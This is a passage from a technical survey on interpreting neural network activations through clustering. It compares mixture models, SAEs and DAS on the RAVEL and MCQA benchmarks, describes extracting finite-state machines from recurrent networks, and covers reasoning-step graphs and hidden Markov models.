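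The other task, MCQA, uses multiple-choice questions with four options, such as one asking the colour of a box after the prompt has stated it. The part to find holds the position of the correct option. If that part is replaced with the same part from a question whose second option is correct, the model should pick the second letter in the original question.

Desiderata-based masking uses labelled examples to choose which parts of an activation to swap. The parts can come from PCA, an SAE or MFA, or they can be the activation's plain coordinates. For MFA, they are the identity of the most likely component and the activation's coordinates within it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) also uses labels, but it learns the directions to swap from them. The table gives the percentage of correct outputs at the best layer. The figures for swapping the whole activation come from Mueller and colleagues.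 The rest come from Shafran and colleagues, who took the scores for methods other than MFA from the benchmark.

| Model and target | Whole activation | PCA | SAE | MFA | Plain coordinates | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 62 | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56 | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 57 | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
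| Gemma, answer position | 77 | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 62 | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57 | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 53 | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, answer position | 68 | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

MFA scores 4 to 15 points higher than the SAE in every row, and higher than plain coordinates in five of the eight. On continents it also scores slightly higher than DAS. But on the answer position, swapping the whole activation scores only about 3 points lower than MFA, and higher than the SAE. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are generally no better than plain coordinates for this purpose.

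The comparison with SAEs is uneven because the SAEs were general-purpose dictionaries, whereas Shafran and colleagues trained new, much smaller mixtures on the benchmark's own training data. They used 25 or 50 components for RAVEL and 100 or 250 for MCQA, and reported the best of four settings for each. MCQA has only about 100 training examples, so some of these mixtures had more components than examples. PCA is a fairer comparison because Mueller and colleagues also computed its components from the benchmark's data. MFA scores 7 to 16 points higher than PCA on RAVEL, but on MCQA it scores 2 points higher for Gemma and 4 points lower for Llama.

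Shafran and colleagues also tested which parts of the mixture mattered. With Gemma, they restricted the mask to centroids. The RAVEL scores hardly changed (86, 64 and 59), but the MCQA score fell from 80 to 39. They then replaced the mixture with a single factor analyser, which has local directions but no division into regions. This analyser matched the full mixture on RAVEL but reached only 35.0% on MCQA for Gemma and 34.8% for Llama.

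On RAVEL, either regions or directions were enough alone, so the good scores there are not evidence that the network stores facts about cities as regions. MCQA does not seem to require regions either, since PCA has none and reached 77.9% and 74.3%. The MCQA results look more favourable to the mixture, because neither half of it was enough alone. But the single factor analyser had at most 50 directions, no more than one component of the mixture, and may have failed only because it had too few. Regions seem to be one way of keeping the description short.

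### Editing with one region at a time

Rumbelow tested exemplar partitioning (EP) on a different version of RAVEL, from SAEBench. This version gives one score for changing the chosen attribute (cause) and another for leaving the other attributes unchanged (isolation). The disentanglement score is the average of the two.

| Direction used for each region | Cause | Isolation | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
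| Region mean | 0.060 | 0.492 | 0.276 |
| Exemplar | 0.051 | 0.529 | 0.290 |

These scores are poor. An edit that did nothing would score 0 for cause and close to 1 for isolation, so its average would be about 0.5. The EP edits almost never produced the intended change and disturbed the other attributes about half the time.

The region picture predicts this result for a method that describes each activation with one region and one coefficient. Such a method has no separate part for the continent, so it can't replace the continent while keeping the language. The dictionary was also very coarse, with 203 regions for all kinds of text, so many cities may have fallen in the same region. A finer dictionary, or one built from text about cities, might do better. Rumbelow reports no SAE score for this test, and the MIB percentages use a different scoring rule, so the result doesn't show how EP compares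 with SAEs or MFA.

### Two patched prompts

The simple clustering study of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tried a blunter intervention, replacing the layer 20 activation of a prompt's last token with a new vector. This vector lay in the direction of a chosen centroid from the overall mean, at the same distance from the mean as the original activation. The study made this change once, then let the model continue writing.

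In the first example, the cluster contained mostly the word "org" in lists of Java software packages, and the prompt ended with "import java". The model normally continued with packages whose names start with "java", but with the change it named packages that start with "org". In the second example, the cluster contained full stops at the ends of sentences, and the prompt broke off after "was". The model normally finished the sentence, but after the change it produced a capital letter, as if starting a new sentence.

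In both cases the model continued as if the last token had been a typical member of the cluster. This is encouraging because the later layers responded sensibly to a centroid, which is an average that the network may never produce. But these are only two examples, and the study doesn't count how often the method works across its 2,048 clusters. Each of the two clusters also corresponds to a particular token, so inserting a real activation from "org" or from a full stop would probably have had the same effect. The examples therefore don't show that the network treats the cluster as a unit. Patching in a random member of the same cluster, and then a member of a neighbouring one, would show whether the boundary between the clusters affects the output.

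## Clusters as the successive states of a computation

A network processing a sequence produces a new activation at every step, so its activations move from cluster to cluster over time. If the same moves recur, a researcher may be able to describe the computation as a short list of states with rules for moving between them.

### Counting transitions

The researcher assigns the activation at each time step to a cluster, then counts how often each cluster follows each other one. If cluster i leads to cluster j on n<sub>ij</sub> occasions, the estimated probability of that move is

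P(i → j) = n<sub>ij</sub> / (n<sub>i1</sub> + … + n<sub>iK</sub>)

A table of these probabilities defines a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. If the network receives an input symbol at each step, the researcher can count the moves separately for each symbol. If each combination of cluster and symbol always leads to the same next cluster, the result is a finite-state machine.

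Suppose a recurrent network reads a string of zeros and ones and has to report whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Its activations form two clusters, A and B. The network starts in A, and the string 10110010 takes it through B, B, A, B, B, B, A and A.

| Current cluster | Next symbol | Moves to A | Moves to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 |

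Each row leads to a single cluster. A zero keeps the network in the same cluster and a one switches it to the other, so A must mean "even" and B "odd". If the researcher ignores the symbols, the same counts give a Markov chain that moves from A to B with probability 2/3 and from B to A with probability 2/5. Those probabilities describe this particular string, because the network's transitions are deterministic.

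### When one cluster covers two states

Now suppose the network has to report whether the number of ones is a multiple of three. It needs three states, for remainders of 0, 1 and 2. K-means with K = 2 might put remainder 0 in cluster A and merge the other two in cluster B. For 600 steps of random input, with the three remainders equally common, the expected counts are:

| Current cluster | Next symbol | Moves to A | Moves to B |
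|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| B | 1 | 100 | 100 |

The last row is contradictory because the same cluster and symbol lead to two different clusters. To repair it, the researcher takes the activations in B that came just before a one and trains a simple classifier to separate those that moved to A from those that stayed in B. The classifier then divides all of B, including the activations that came before a zero, whose next move doesn't show which half they belong to. After the split, successive ones lead from A to the first half of B, then to the second half, then back to A. Splitting a cluster can create new contradictions in the clusters that lead into it, so the researcher has to check those again.

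Contradictory transitions are a sign that K is too small for the computation, and squared error can't provide this sign. A few contradictions may only come from mislabelled activations near a cluster boundary, so a conflict has to occur several times before it justifies splitting a cluster.

Splitting one state across several clusters is easier to fix than merging several states into one. Hopcroft's algorithm merges states that are equivalent, meaning that no future input could make their outputs differ. It is therefore safer to start with too many clusters than too few, provided there is enough data to count the transitions from each.

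### State machines from recurrent networks

*Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (Ginn, Palmer and Hulden, 2026) traces this method to work by Giles and colleagues in 1991 and 1992. The early studies recovered the correct finite-state machines from networks trained on small artificial languages. Omlin and Giles (1996) divided the range of each hidden unit into equal intervals and treated each box that the activations visited as a state. The number of possible boxes grows exponentially with the number of units, so this division is practical only for small networks or coarse intervals. Casey (1996) proved that if a recurrent network robustly learns a language defined by a finite-state machine, its activation space must be organised to match that machine.

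Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) refined the partition of activation space during extraction rather than fixing it in advance. Their method proposes a machine, compares it with the network, and uses any string on which their outputs differ to refine either the machine or the partition. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, instead started with a separate state for every prefix of a training string. They merged two states only if their activations were similar and the resulting machine still gave the correct outputs on the training strings.

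In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) followed such a machine as it formed. They trained a network with 100 hidden units on the odd-or-even task, using every string of up to ten symbols. They counted two activations as the same state if the distance between them was tiny, rather than running k-means. During training, the network developed a separate state for each string, which would make 2,047 states including the empty string. When the training error reached zero, the states began to merge. Once the machine had become finite, the network was also accurate on much longer strings, and they tested it on up to 10,000 symbols.

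In each of the 103,460 pairs of activations that merged, both activations had the same correct output for every possible continuation. Van Rossem and Saxe explain the mergers by continuity. If two nearby activations should produce the same outputs and one already does, training can correct the other by moving it closer to the first.

The final machine still had far more than two states, but Hopcroft's algorithm reduced it to the expected two. Activation space can therefore contain many more clusters than the task requires states. K-means with K = 2 would not necessarily separate odd from even here, because equivalent states may be far apart.

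This account applies less well to transformers. Two identical activations in a recurrent network lead to identical results if the same symbols follow, but in a transformer they can lead to different results because later steps also draw on earlier tokens. Van Rossem and Saxe trained a one-layer transformer on modular subtraction and saw no clear mergers among its hidden activations, though its attention patterns did merge.

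### Transducers for real words

Ginn and colleagues applied the method to real languages. A finite-state transducer is a state machine that also outputs text at each move, for example turning "run" plus tags for the third person singular into "runs". The procedure has five steps:

1. Align each input string with its output, so that every input symbol has a piece of output.
2. Train a small recurrent network to predict the output for each symbol.
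3. Run the network on the training strings and on further artificial strings, and save its activations.
4. Standardise the activations and cluster them with k-means.
5. Count the transitions, keep the commonest one for each cluster and symbol, and split clusters whose conflicting transitions occur more often than a chosen threshold.

The table averages the reported test accuracies over languages, giving each language equal weight. OSTIA is an older algorithm that uses no network and merges states whenever no training example contradicts the merge. DD-OSTIA is a variant that considers the states in a different order.

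| Task | Languages | OSTIA | DD-OSTIA | K-means extraction | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflecting words | 22 | 16% | 17% | 76% | 90% |
| Spelling to pronunciation | 15 | 6% | 9% | 33% | not reported |
| Modernising old spellings | 7 | 44% | 43% | 51% | not reported |

The gain on inflection is very large. Ginn and colleagues attribute it to the network's activations, in which states with similar continuations tend to lie close together. The gain on old spellings is small, and OSTIA did better in three of the seven languages.

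Splitting a cluster cannot always resolve its contradictory transitions. In pronunciation, for example, the "c" in "cat" and the "c" in "cent" need different sounds, but a network that reads from left to right has not yet seen the next letter when it reaches the "c". No split can separate the two cases, because the activation doesn't contain the information that distinguishes them.

Ginn and colleagues also tried OPTICS and DBSCAN, two methods that find dense groups, and found no clear benefit over k-means, but they give no figures for the comparison. The splitting step can repair a poor initial grouping, so it may hide differences between clustering methods.

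These results show that clusters can make a useful state machine, but they are weaker evidence that ordinary networks contain one. The researchers added a penalty during training to encourage the network to behave like a state machine. They also tuned the number of clusters for accuracy on held-out words, within a range from 50 to the number of distinct activations. For Cebuano, the extracted transducer had 280 states and the handwritten one had 30, yet both were 86.5% accurate.

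### Discrete codes trained into the network

Alex Tamkin, Mohammad Taufeeque and Noah Goodman took this intervention further in *Codebook Features* (2023). At each layer, they replaced the activation with the sum of a few vectors from a learned list, called a codebook, and fine-tuned the network to work under that restriction. This would work like k-means if the sum had only one vector, but with several it resembles a sparse dictionary whose coefficients are all 1.

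The restriction reduced performance only modestly. On sequences from a state machine with more states than the network had neurons, different states received different codes. Switching on a state's code made the network continue the sequence as if it were in that state. Language models with up to 410 million parameters also had codes for recognisable topics, such as months of the year.

A codebook is an exact list of the states available to the modified network, so there is no reconstruction error. However, the original network may have worked differently.

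### Graphs of reasoning steps

Recent language models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Researchers have clustered the steps in these chains to see whether the models return to the same few operations. *Understanding Reasoning Ability of Language Models* (Wang, Amayuelas et al., 2024) treats a chain of reasoning as a random walk between hidden states. It represents each step by the average activation over the question and all the steps so far, and clusters these averages. Such an average changes slowly. If the steps are equally long, the twentieth moves it only about a twentieth of the way towards that step's own average, so neighbouring steps will often share a cluster whatever they contain.

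Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Topology of Reasoning*, averaged the activations over each line of text. They ran k-means with K = 200 on the averages and drew an arrow from each line's cluster to the next line's. Some clusters were easy to recognise. One contained multiplications, another additions, and a third lines beginning with "Wait", in which the model reconsiders its work.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model trained to reason at length, returned to earlier clusters about five times per problem, more often than Qwen2.5-32B, the model it was built from. Its graphs also had a larger diameter, which is the longest of the shortest routes between connected clusters, measured by the distances between centroids. The difference in how many graphs contained a return held for K = 50, 100 and 200.

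The length of the reasoning could explain much of this. Suppose a model moves at random among 200 clusters and never stays in the same one for two steps in a row. It will return to an earlier cluster in 17% of ten-step chains, 88% of 30-step chains and more than 99% of 50-step chains. The diameter also tends to grow with length, because each new cluster extends the path. Comparing chains with the same number of steps would show whether the reasoning model still returns to earlier clusters more often.

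The count of returns also depends very little on the order of the steps, because it is the largest number of repeat visits to any one cluster. It therefore measures repetition more than the structure of an argument. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, Minegishi and colleagues found a return in every graph from the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and in a smaller share of graphs from the 32-billion-parameter model, yet the smaller model was less accurate. They suggest that many of its returns came from switching between languages.

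### Very small SAEs as a clustering method

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues used SAEs for a similar purpose in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2026). They averaged the activations within each of about 430,000 sentences of reasoning, then trained SAEs on the averages with only 5 to 50 features, at most three of them active per sentence. The most active feature can serve as the sentence's label, which makes the SAE a clustering method with overlapping groups.

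To choose the size, they trained SAEs with 5 to 50 features, in steps of 5, at six layers of each of nine models. A language model named each feature from example sentences. Another language model judged whether it could recognise a category's sentences from its description, how well sentences fitted their assigned category, and how different the categories were from one another. The average of these scores rose with size but levelled off at around 10 to 20 features. The researchers selected between 5 and 15 for each model, as in the elbow method but using judgements of meaning instead of squared error.

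For the smallest model, the categories included arithmetic, algebraic manipulation, definitions of symbols, announcements of the next step and statements of the final answer. Another category, legal findings, reflects the subject of some questions more than a general type of reasoning. A person labelled the 15 categories of a larger model without seeing the names a language model had given them. Of the person's labels, 8 matched those names fully and 6 partly. The person tended to name the content, such as calculating physical properties, where the language model named a function, such as applying known formulas. The sentences in a category may therefore share a subject as well as a role in the argument.

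The categories seemed stable. Across five SAEs with different random seeds, 93.3% of matched features had a cosine similarity above 0.7, far more than Paulo and Belrose found for large dictionaries. But Venhoff and colleagues also report that the directions within a single SAE usually had cosine similarities close to 1 with each other. If that was true of these SAEs, even unrelated features could pass the 0.7 cut-off. The similarity of unmatched pairs would show how demanding the test was.

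The best evidence that the categories matter comes from steering. The researchers let a base model write an answer. Wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different token, they added a vector trained for the category of the most active SAE feature. For two models trained by reinforcement learning, this closed about 77% of the gap in accuracy between the base model and the reasoning model. Choosing the category at random closed only 20% to 28%. So the labels carry information about what to do next. But each vector was trained on its own category's tokens, so another consistent way of dividing the sentences might show a similar drop when the category is chosen at random. The main experiments don't include k-means, so they don't show whether an SAE finds such categories better than k-means does.

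### What a hidden Markov model adds

All of these methods label each step without looking at the steps around it. A hidden Markov model (HMM) chooses the labels and the transition probabilities together. It assumes that an unseen state s<sub>t</sub> follows a Markov chain and that each state produces activations from its own distribution. The probability of a sequence of states and activations is

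P(s<sub>1</sub>)p(x<sub>1</sub> | s<sub>1</sub>) × P(s<sub>1</sub> → s<sub>2</sub>)p(x<sub>2</sub> | s<sub>2</sub>) × … × P(s<sub>T−1</sub> → s<sub>T</sub>)p(x<sub>T</sub> | s<sub>T</sub>)

A Gaussian mixture is the special case in which the next state has the same probabilities whatever the current one is.

Suppose there are two states, A and B, and each continues to the next step with probability 0.95. An activation fits both equally well, so a mixture with equal weights gives each a responsibility of 0.5. If the steps before and after are clearly in state A, an HMM gives A a probability of 0.95² / (0.95² + 0.05²), or 99.7%. Even if the activation fitted B ten times better, A would still have a probability of 97%.

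An HMM can also separate two states that produce the same activations if different states follow them. This could help tell remainders of 1 and 2 apart if a researcher had reduced the activations to a few dimensions in which the two overlap.

In high dimensions, however, the neighbouring steps may hardly matter. In this example they change the odds by a factor of at most 361, or about e<sup>6</sup>. The activation alone typically gives odds of about e<sup>46</sup> for the two components in 2,304 dimensions that were 9.6 standard deviations apart. An HMM fitted to raw activations would then assign nearly the same labels as a mixture. It should be more useful after dimension reduction, or when the states overlap.

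A switching model goes a step further by giving each state its own rule for the next activation:

x<sub>t+1</sub> = A<sub>s</sub>x<sub>t</sub> + b<sub>s</sub> + noise

Here A<sub>s</sub> is a matrix and b<sub>s</sub> a vector, both specific to state s. Two states can then cover the same region of activation space and differ only in how the activation moves through it, a distinction k-means can't make.

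### Continuous motion that looks discrete

Transition counts will produce a table of states even when the network has no discrete states. Suppose an activation moves steadily round a circle, completing a turn every 60 steps. K-means with K = 3 divides the circle into three arcs. The activation spends 20 steps in each arc, so the counts give a 95% chance of staying and a 5% chance of moving to the next. This looks like a chain with three persistent states, and with K = 6 it would look like a chain with six.

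The time spent in each cluster can reveal this. In a Markov chain with a 5% chance of leaving a cluster at each step, visits last 20 steps on average, with a standard deviation of about 19.5. On the circle, every full visit lasts 20 steps. The order of the clusters can also reveal it, since the activation always moves to the next arc in the same direction.

Noise makes these signs harder to interpret. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks to produce sequences with the same statistics as those from an HMM. The networks received random noise as input and output one of three symbols at each step. They reproduced the HMM's symbol and transition frequencies, which might suggest that each network has a separate stable state for each state of the HMM.

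The researchers found no such states. Without noise, the activations settled at a single point from every starting point they tried. With noise, the activations moved around closed loops, slowly in some regions and quickly in others. In each slow region, one output symbol was the most likely, so clustering the activations would probably identify these regions as states. These labels would describe the output well but wrongly suggest that the network could stay in each state without noise.

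The number of slow regions could also differ from the number of states in the HMM. In one family of HMMs, two to five states formed a chain, and the output probabilities changed gradually from one end to the other. Networks trained on the longer chains developed no additional slow regions. Their output layer mapped positions on the loop to the intermediate probabilities. For HMMs in which every state could lead to every other, the networks developed several loops connecting different pairs of slow regions.

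Torre and colleagues found the difference by changing the input noise. Removing the noise made the activations collapse to one point, and increasing its variance made the loops larger. Counting transitions between output symbols could not have revealed the difference, because these networks matched the transition statistics of real HMMs.
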